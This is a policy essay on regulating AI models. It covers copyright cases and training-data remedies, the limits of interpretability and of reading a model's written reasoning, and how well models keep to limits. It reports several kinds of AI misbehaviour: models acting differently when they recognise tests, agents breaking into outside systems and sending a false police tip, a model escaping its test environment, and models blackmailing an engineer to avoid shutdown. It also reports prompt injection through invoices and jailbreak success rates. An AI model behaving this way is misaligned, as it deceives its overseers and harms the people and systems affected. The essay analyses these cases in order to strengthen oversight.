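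The EU's Court of Justice could settle some of this. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, began with a Hungarian news site's article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The publisher claims that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court on 3 November 2026. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026), reports that he considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He added that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

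Szpunar's (2026) advice in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* does not bind the judges, and he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. Even so, his general rule is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's suggestion that unavoidable memorisation could rule out unlicensed training. A separate case on the exception, brought against the image dataset LAION, is before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

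Szpunar's main advice concerned articles that Gemini fetches from the web while answering. He thought an answer could infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot had bypassed a paywall, or if it reused the article's wording so recognisably that users no longer needed the original. Anyone remains free to repeat facts. Fetched text need not be in the model's weights, so an investigator testing for memorisation has to switch off web search first.

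### Fair use and the Anthropic settlement

American copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining, so developers rely on fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models, and both ruled that the training in their cases was lawful.

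In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also found it fair for Anthropic to scan the large numbers of printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than 7 million pirated books, and Alsup held that fair use did not cover keeping them in a permanent library. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users infringing text, and Alsup noted that they "would have a different case" if it had.

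Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, a sum that Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, describes as a new ceiling for such claims. The main terms were:

- about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works, before legal costs
- destruction of the pirated files
- release of claims over past conduct only, with no release for infringing outputs
- no licence for future training.

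The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. Its size makes sense given American statutory damages, which normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement. For 482,000 works, the total would range from about $360 million to $72 billion. Another developer could avoid the same claim by buying a copy of each book, which would cost far less than $3,000 each and leave the author with the price of one sale.

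In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought large numbers of competing machine-written books could defeat a fair use defense in many other cases. He also noted that Meta's Llama models could not produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Findings by Cooper and colleagues suggest that some other authors would have had much stronger evidence.

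The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use. It distinguished both Californian cases because Suno's training material had reappeared in its outputs. The ruling does not bind American judges, but the US Copyright Office had taken a related position in a May 2025 report, which considered that weights could infringe the reproduction right if they had memorised substantial protected expression. An American author with good extraction evidence may therefore have a claim that the plaintiffs in Bartz did not make.

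### Remedies from opt-outs to deletion

**Opt-outs** are the easiest remedy, but they work only if they are in place before the data is collected. A website owner can tell a particular company's crawler to stay away by adding lines to robots.txt, a file that crawlers read. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid reservation of rights and thinks that even a website's terms of use could suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand them. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also plan to respect a joint signal against AI training, but it does not cover pages that a chatbot fetches while answering.

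The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, commits developers who sign it to respect robots.txt and other established signals. They must also not bypass paywalls, avoid sites that authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers, reduce the risk of infringing outputs and provide a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing does not protect a developer in a copyright case, and the Munich court quoted the Code's statement that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

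An opt-out has no effect on models that have already trained on the material. In practice, only whoever runs a website can opt out, through its robots.txt file. If a magazine publishes a short story and readers paste it into thirty forums, the author controls none of those thirty-one files. A nurse whose name is on a staff list is worse off, because she may not know that the list is online.

**Licences** pay rights holders and give developers reliable, well-labelled material. They suit large catalogues such as that of Getty Images, which agreed in June 2026 to license its pictures to OpenAI for display (Gould, 2026, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*). Individual negotiations are impractical for billions of web pages, so smaller rights holders need a body such as GEMA to bargain for them. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position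 it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's advice assumes publishers can bargain with a company like Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that depends on the other party for its readers gains little from a right to refuse. Licences also do little to protect personal data, since a broker who sells a staff list cannot consent for a nurse named on it.

**Output filters** compare an answer with a list of protected works or private details and block the answer if it matches. A developer can add a filter within days, and it can stop long word-for-word copies. Szpunar's advice gives companies a reason to add one, because he would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing answers unless it had taken credible and effective measures against them.

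A filter that requires a close match misses paraphrases and translations, while a looser one blocks harmless text. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to produce certain names, including David Mayer, a name many people share. The company also has to keep a record of the nurse's address so that the filter can recognise it. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

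**Unlearning** changes the weights themselves. In the simplest method, the developer trains the model further to make the unwanted text less likely while keeping its performance on other text. The software adjusts the weights to minimise

L(text to keep) − λ × L(text to forget)

where L is the loss and λ sets how hard the training pushes against the unwanted text. If λ is too low, the model still recites the text. If it is too high, the model starts to lose other knowledge, or produces nonsense, because the loss on the unwanted text can rise without limit. Newer methods therefore weaken the push as the text becomes unlikely. The developer also has to decide what counts as the text. Removing a novel should not remove what the model knows about its author, but reviews and fan sites in the corpus may quote half the best passages.

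The ideal test of unlearning compares the resulting model with one trained from scratch without the material. Shi and colleagues (2024) did this in *MUSE* for eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods made the models less able to recite the text word for word or answer questions about it. But all but one left strong statistical signs of which documents they were meant to remove, and the methods often damaged the models' general abilities. They also worked poorly for large removals and for successive requests, which is how the public would submit them.

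Other tests check whether unlearning removes the material or only makes it harder to retrieve. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) rounded the weights to four bits each, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. Unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability left an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83 per cent after. The unlearning had altered the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change.

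Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten. The models then recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other such facts, which were not in the retraining data. These studies used small models, and methods may improve, but their results do not support treating unlearning as erasure, since it is closer to a filter inside the model.

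**Retraining** without the material comes closest to true erasure. Beam's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating it on chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 2.3 million chip-hours and cost $4.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. On the same assumptions, a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $50 million to retrain. Neither figure includes staff, post-training or new safety tests.

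No developer could do this for each request, but most train new models regularly. A regulator could require developers to keep a list of material to exclude from the next model and to filter it from the current model's answers in the meantime. The list has to cover copies and quotations as well as the original file. It also has to cover text generated by older models, because if one of them has memorised the nurse's address, the address could end up in the next model's synthetic training data.

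**Deleting the model** is the most drastic remedy, and it destroys the developer's lawful work along with the unlawful. The US Federal Trade Commission has used it against narrow systems. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures, and in 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete similar technology. The European Data Protection Board accepts that authorities may order the erasure of an unlawfully trained model. Deleting a general-purpose model over one person's address would be disproportionate, since millions of people may use the model. The case for deletion is stronger if most of the corpus was unlawful or the developer ignored earlier orders. However, a deletion order can't retrieve weights that the public has already downloaded.

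### What a regulator can verify from outside

| Remedy | What an outsider can check | What requires the developer's records or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Whether a named crawler visited after the opt-out | Whether the material arrived by another route |
| Licence | Whether the rights holder signed and received payment | Whether unlicensed works stayed out of the corpus |
| Output filter | Whether test requests still produce the material | Whether the weights still hold it |
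| Unlearning | Whether the chatbot still recites the material | Whether it returns after rounding or further training |
| Retraining | Whether the company has released a new model | Whether the new corpus excludes the material |
| Deletion | Whether the public service has closed | Whether copies of the weights remain |

A regulator can verify an output filter more fully than other measures, because a filter is meant only to change what users receive. Inspectors can submit a few thousand varied requests through ordinary accounts, without telling the company which works or people they are checking. But they cannot tell from the answers whether the company has unlearned the material or only filtered it.

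Opt-outs are easier to check for some companies than for others. Website owners can see in their logs which crawlers fetched their pages, provided the crawlers identify themselves honestly. But Google-Extended, Google's opt-out for AI training, has no crawler of its own. Google's ordinary crawlers still fetch the pages for search and other purposes, so the logs look the same whether or not Google respects the opt-out.

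To verify unlearning, inspectors need the weights, or at least the token probabilities. If the probability that a model produces a passage has fallen from 61 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a tester who prompts it once will probably not see the passage, but 176 attempts would still have about a 60 per cent chance of producing it at least once. With the weights, inspectors can calculate the probability directly and compare it with that of similar text the model never saw. They can then round the weights, train the model briefly on related material and measure again. A developer unwilling to hand over its weights could let inspectors run these tests on its own premises.

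## Looking inside a model: what inspection shows and what can be required

Anyone with a model's weights can record the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. Researchers call these numbers activations, and each layer typically produces thousands of them for every token. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these activations that explain what the model does, and a regulator might want to use their findings as evidence. For instance, a company that sorts job applications with a language model might have to show that the model does not mark people down for their age.

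### Four methods

A probe is a small formula that predicts some property of the input from the internal activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can work out applicants' ages from CVs that give no date of birth. They record its activity on a few thousand CVs from people whose ages they know, and fit

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where x is the activity, p is the estimated probability that the applicant is over 50, and w and b are the numbers that the fitting sets. With lists of only two numbers, w might be (2, −1) and b might be −1. For a CV that produces the activity (1.5, 0.5), w·x + b is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is 82 per cent.

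If the probe works on new CVs, the activity contains information about age, but the model may not use it when ranking people. The probe may also be detecting something that is merely associated with age, such as having a fax number, so careful testers include some young applicants with fax numbers. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that such a simple formula cannot extract.

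Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is supposed to find the model's concepts without such guidance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the assumption behind it, which is that the activity is a sum of a few "features" drawn from a very long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

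Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. Training keeps the reconstruction close to x while penalising the sum of the strengths.

Given three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1), both d₁ + 2d₂ and 2.2d₁ + 1.6d₃ exactly reproduce the activity (2.2, 1.6). The strengths total 3 in the first combination and 3.8 in the second, so training, which penalises total strength, favours the first. If d₁ is usually strong in texts about pensions and d₂ in texts about boats, a researcher will conclude that the model is processing something about pensions and boats. But the first combination was chosen because of the penalty, and the model's own computation may use the second, so a list of features is a set of hypotheses about the model.

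Circuit tracing follows the influence of one part of a model on another. Given "The capital of Austria lies on the river", a model should continue with "Danube", and a researcher may want to know whether it got there by way of Vienna. A common estimate of a unit's contribution is

contribution ≈ a × ∂s/∂a

where a is the unit's activation and s is the model's score for "Danube". If a unit that responds to Vienna has an activation of 3, and a small increase raises the score at a rate of 0.9, its contribution is about 2.7. The researcher then repeats the calculation for the units that feed into it, and ends up with a diagram leading from Austria through Vienna to the Danube. The estimate extrapolates from a tiny change, so it can be wrong about what would happen if the unit were switched off. The diagram also covers only one answer to one prompt.

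Interventions test cause and effect directly. The researcher replaces the activations of the Vienna unit and any related units with those recorded for Paris in a question about France. If the answer changes to "Seine", the model was using that route. In a well-known public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic set its chatbot's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge artificially high, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*. The chatbot then kept bringing up the bridge.

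That shows what a feature can do when someone forces it far above its usual level, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. Switching a unit off can also mislead. If nothing changes, the unit may still have been contributing, because other units can supply the same information. For the CV model, the most useful experiment would be to suppress the age signal by a realistic amount and see whether the ranking changes.

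### How much researchers can read

A neuron is one of the network's basic units, and produces a single number from many inputs. Neurons don't always have a single meaning. One in an early image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that a neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

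Autoencoders have since done badly in some simple checks. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity out of 3,200 known features to compare an autoencoder's output with the right answer. In the more realistic of two set-ups, four leading types of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

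The team then tested a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values. If training finds real concepts, the partly random versions should do much worse. They scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found real concepts, though the results do not prove that trained autoencoders find nothing real.

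*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gathers further negative results. In one, retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start reproduced only about 30 per cent of its features. Two auditors examining the same model in good faith could therefore give a court quite different lists of its features. In another, probes built on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression, the formula in the CV example.

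Meanwhile, some researchers have returned to studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through neurons and found that these were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, without training a second network. Cammarata (2026) goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to produce some of the original evidence that neurons were muddled, and now calls that evidence a misreading.

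Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. On that basis, about 90 per cent of those in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Many neurons that seemed to detect a jumble of unrelated things turned out to have started with one idea and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

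The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on it because it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or three is partly subjective. If a statute required "90 per cent interpretable neurons", developers would be tempted to choose the definition that suited them.

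*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, avoids some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. It describes a neuron in a small Llama model that adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs never mentioned the name. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. The study also found that someone usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, though most of the neurons involved represent related concepts.

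A model can have readable parts and still not be fully explained. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the descriptions could be used to repair 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, so they left out more than a quarter of what the neuron did.

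A 2.9 per cent rise in loss can also correspond to a large cut in training compute. On the curve used for illustration in the first section, with an exponent of −0.05 and no floor, it corresponds to about 44 per cent less compute, since 1.029⁻²⁰ is about 0.56. With a floor, the gap is wider. Bushnaq (2024) made this argument about sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Inserting one of the best then available into a model usually cut the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Newer autoencoders may do better, but an explanation that accounts for most of the loss can still leave out most of what makes the model useful.

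Larger models also take more work to inspect. Goodfire measured weak activations in only one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models. To stay within the same 2.9 per cent, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At ten seconds per description, a person would need roughly a hundred working days to read the neuron descriptions for a single token in the largest model. In practice another AI model will do the reading, and an inspector will have to decide how far to trust that model as well.

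The most important objection for a regulator comes from the blogger testingthewaters (2026), who argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation is valuable if it predicts what a model will do in new situations. Researchers should therefore test their explanations on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron results hold for closed models, whose designs are secret, although Cammarata reports similar findings for Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model.

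Two of the biggest research teams have scaled back their goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year, towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A law that made release conditional on a complete explanation would require something that neither team now treats as its main goal.

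### Internal evidence in safety assessments

Partial explanations can still be useful, and developers have begun to use them before releasing models. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that, because the model might have recognised the tests, Anthropic's researchers altered its internal activity during the audit to weaken that recognition. Outside testers could not have run this experiment by changing the prompts alone, because a prompt that looks less like a test also differs in other ways.

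Anthropic published a measure of how often Claude Mythos 5.2, released in 2026, showed signs of internally treating a situation as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for these signs. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three other recent Claude models.

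As cheema objects, Anthropic said little about how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, and without that information nobody can correct the audit's results. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts, and the model recognises 430 of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of the rest. The audit will record a rate of about 0.57 per cent, little more than half the true one. If the recognition makes no difference, the recorded rate needs no correction. Comparing the two groups of transcripts would not reliably show the effect of recognition, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most likely to elicit misbehaviour. An intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence, and a regulator could ask for its result alongside the 43 per cent figure.

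Internal evidence is also useful after something has gone wrong. Lindsey writes that inquiries into recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI agents on real systems, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The answer can determine the remedy. If an agent broke into a server because it misidentified the server as part of an exercise, the developer should look at how the exercises are labeled. An agent that broke in after identifying the server as real has a more serious fault.

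Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on several practical tasks. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the researchers had trained into models. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Most of the unlearning methods the researchers tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, which agrees with the retraining experiments in the previous section. All this work used open-weight models, mostly with faults the researchers had planted, so the auditors knew there was something to find.

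### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes no special tools. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports on a July 2025 position paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere recommended monitoring this reasoning to oversee models and spot the "intent to misbehave".

The design of a standard transformer gives a reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token (52 in Beam), and a result from the last layer can return to the first only through the text the model has written. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down some of the intermediate results.

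A model asked for 17 × 24 × 31 might write that 17 × 24 = 408 and then give 12,648. An inspector can change 408 to 418 in the text and have the model continue from there. If it answers 12,958, it was relying on the written figure. If it still answers 12,648, it either corrected for the change or had worked out the product in some other way. In both cases, the written steps are not a full account of how it reached the answer.

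But nothing in the training makes the text a faithful record. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, so the text has to help the model reach that answer but need not mention everything that influenced it. The text also doesn't show the computation in the model's layers that produces each token. The CV model may write that one applicant has "more relevant experience" when the deciding factor was the year of the other applicant's degree. Testers can check this by changing only that year. If the ranking flips and the stated reason stays the same, the reason was incomplete at best.

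A model's written reasoning is therefore better evidence that something went wrong than that nothing did. For example, if a model sets out a step-by-step plan to falsify test results and then carries it out, the written plan is strong evidence of what happened.

It is also becoming a weaker guide in newer models. OpenAI has reported this for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

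OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 set off a public argument about whether the company had chosen to make the model's thinking less transparent. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, noted a report by The Information that OpenAI had used a new technique to improve Astra's performance, which might also have made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputed the report. It said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional and the model's thinking had not moved into a hidden layer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless expected models to become harder to monitor over time.

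Whether the loss was deliberate matters a good deal to a legislator, though not to someone investigating an incident. If one technique is responsible, a law can discourage it, but that law would achieve very little if models need to write less down as they become more capable.

### What a law could require

A legislature could rely on **black-box testing**, which judges a model only by its outputs. For some questions, this is the better evidence. To find out whether the CV model discriminates by age, a tester can change the dates on 10,000 CVs and count how often the ranking changes, without knowing which neurons are responsible. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that knowledge of a model's mechanism is unnecessary where others can check its outputs independently. It also argues that such knowledge is not enough where nobody has limited the model's use or is answerable for it. Tran pointed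 out that medicines reach patients on similar terms.

The argument is weakest where the outputs that matter are rare, as with backdoors, or where the model can detect that it is being tested. Repeated incidents in areas where the tests had found nothing would show a regulator that the tests had failed, so the regulator should keep the test results and compare them with later incident reports.

Regulators could also require developers to **report internal evidence** about their largest models. This would reveal findings such as the 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which outsiders could not have obtained themselves. The danger is that a company will report a reassuring explanation that is wrong. Suppose its researchers test twenty false explanations of why its model is safe, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and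 the company will be tempted to publish the one that passed.

A reporting rule can guard against this by requiring the developer to state in advance what its explanation implies for a set of new cases chosen by the regulator. If the explanation predicts the developer's own examples well and the regulator's badly, it was probably fitted to the developer's examples. The developer should also compare the method with a crude alternative, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their partly random autoencoders, and report how much of the behaviour the explanation leaves out. Regulators should use such reports mainly as a source of warnings, because internal signs of a dangerous tendency justify further testing even when the method is unreliable, while a failure to find any should not excuse a developer from other tests.

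A third possibility is to require developers to **give notice when a new model is harder to inspect** than its predecessor. This would place little burden on them, leave them free to choose their designs, and give the authorities time to ask for more testing or closer supervision. If a change of design triggered the duty, Astra would have raised the same question on which OpenAI and The Information disagreed. OpenAI would have had to give notice whatever the cause if the trigger were instead a measured decline in how well the model can be inspected.

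To measure a decline, inspectors could give the old and new models the same set of tasks with known faults, and count how many faults the inspectors can explain from the written reasoning and internal activity. If they explain 80 out of 100 for the old model and 60 for the new one, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A drop from 80 to 75 easily could be, so the law would have to set a minimum number of tasks as well as a margin. Developers might train their models to do well on a published set, but the regulator would be able to detect this with a second, unpublished set. Confirming the results that rely on internal activity requires access to the weights.

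The strictest choice is to **forbid designs that inspectors cannot follow**. *Suspicious Minds*, a 2026 article by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter in the legal publication Lawfare, provides the principle behind such a ban. It argues that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability", because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. The article starts from the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems at the AI platform Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

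The principle applies most strongly to agents of this kind. If a person or company does such things, investigators can look for messages, notes and witnesses to establish what the culprit knew. For an AI agent, the only comparable evidence may be its written reasoning and internal activity. A developer that chose a design that didn't provide this evidence would gain the extra capability while other people bore much of the risk, as with filters that let dangerous material through.

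But a ban would reduce performance by an amount that is hard to know in advance. On the same illustrative curve, a readable design that raised a model's loss by 1 per cent would need about 22 per cent more training compute to catch up. That would add $11 million to the $50 million run estimated in the previous section, which a large developer could afford. A design that raised loss by 5 per cent would need about 2.7 times the compute. Requiring a model to write out more of its reasoning would also make every answer slower and more expensive, and would not guarantee that the extra text was accurate.

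A model can sometimes be made easier to inspect without becoming less capable. In 2022 Anthropic tested a design called SoLU, which changes one step in each neuron's calculation. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that the design raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35 to 60 per cent without loss of performance, though it may have made other features harder to find. Cammarata reports a more encouraging case from image models, where changes that engineers had made to help deep networks learn also made nearly all the neurons in the last layer readable. These results weaken the case against O'Keefe and Winter's principle, but also the case for enforcing it with a ban.

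The greater difficulty is that the science is too young to write into a statute. A law passed in 2022 might have required SoLU, which improved one measure and perhaps hid things that the measure missed. A law passed in 2024 would probably have required lists of autoencoder features, and companies might now be paying to produce lists that partly random networks can nearly match. In 2026 the neuron is back in fashion as the unit of analysis. Legislators who want a ban would have to define it by what inspectors can find out about a model, using tests that have already been shown to work and that regulators can update. A duty to give notice would produce the measurements needed to check those tests, model by model, before anyone had to set the limit.

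## Requiring evidence that a model follows instructions and limits

A developer that cannot explain a model's answers may still be able to show how often the model keeps to its limits. Suppose a bank offers an assistant that reads customers' emails and pays their bills. The bank wants it never to pay a new recipient without the customer's confirmation. Ordinary payment software can enforce that limit with one line of code. With a pretrained model, the developer and the bank rely on training, instructions and filters, which make an unconfirmed payment less likely but don't rule it out.

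### Training on examples and rewards

Post-training usually starts with example answers. The developer collects conversations in which an assistant asks for confirmation before paying, and trains the model on them with the same loss as in pretraining. Each example makes the model more likely to ask in similar conversations, but the probability of paying without asking never reaches zero, because the last step of the calculation uses an exponential, which is always positive. The examples also cover only a tiny part of what customers' emails will contain.

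In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each answer a score r, such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Developers can also have another AI model make the choices, which costs much less. They then adjust the model to maximise the average of

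r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the request, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model now gives to that answer and π₀ is the probability that it gave before this training began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Without it, training would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, such as goblins.

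The penalty also preserves some of the old behaviour. The optimal model under this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the assistant initially pays without asking 20 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for asking and 0 for paying. After optimal training, it would still pay without asking about once in 600 times with β at 0.2, and about once in 88,000 times with β at 0.1. A smaller β lowers the rate further but gives the reward model's mistakes more influence, and no value above zero removes the behaviour completely. These figures hold only for requests like those in the training, since the objective does not directly constrain the model's answers to other requests.

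### Principles, instructions and filters

Some developers write down the principles they want a model to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. A developer can have an AI model score answers against these principles, or train its own model on texts that discuss them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on such texts after pretraining and before the usual post-training. Models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier texts discussed. An inspector therefore can't determine what values fine-tuning taught a model from the fine-tuning examples alone. A published constitution shows what the developer intended, not what the model learned.

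The bank can add its own system instructions, which the software places before every conversation. They take effect immediately and cost almost nothing. But the model receives them as tokens in the same stream as the customer's messages and the emails it reads. Post-training makes the model more likely to give the bank's instructions priority, but nothing in the network's design enforces that priority. A fraudster may hide instructions for the assistant in an invoice, and sometimes the assistant will follow them.

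Output filters can screen for dangerous requests and answers as well as protected works, often using small models. They make both kinds of error described in the section on screening. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or limit models in use, and found that controls outside a model can survive fine-tuning that removes its built-in limits. Fifteen already had working commercial technology, but Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that ran the model itself.

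The bank has one way to get a guarantee, which is to put the line of code back. If the payment system rejects any transfer to a new recipient without a confirmation from the customer's phone, the limit holds whatever the assistant outputs. This works for limits that ordinary software can check, such as sums, recipients and access to files, but such software cannot check whether an answer gives dangerous medical advice or helps someone plan a poisoning.

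### Resistance to misuse and planted instructions

Published results on misuse are percentages, such as Beam's refusal of 88.9 per cent of harmful requests. In January 2025, Anthropic reported a test of filters against 10,000 machine-written attempts to obtain dangerous help. The attempts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent of the time with the filters. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, so the filters were worth using, but more than 400 attempts still got through.

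Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, gives success rates for attacks that used planted instructions. The test included only strong attacks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. The best competing models in the same comparison did worse. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in 99 per cent of cases with a hundred attempts. The lower figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time and was much weaker against others. A single average does not show this difference, which matters because a fraudster can succeed using only the attacks that the model resists poorly.

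### How far the training carries over

Developers can train a model on only a small sample of the situations it will meet, so the value of post-training depends on how well it generalises. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called this the "fundamental challenge" of alignment, the effort to make models act on the values their developers intend.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional dilemmas. The 2026 paper used three tests of this kind, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Each test gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

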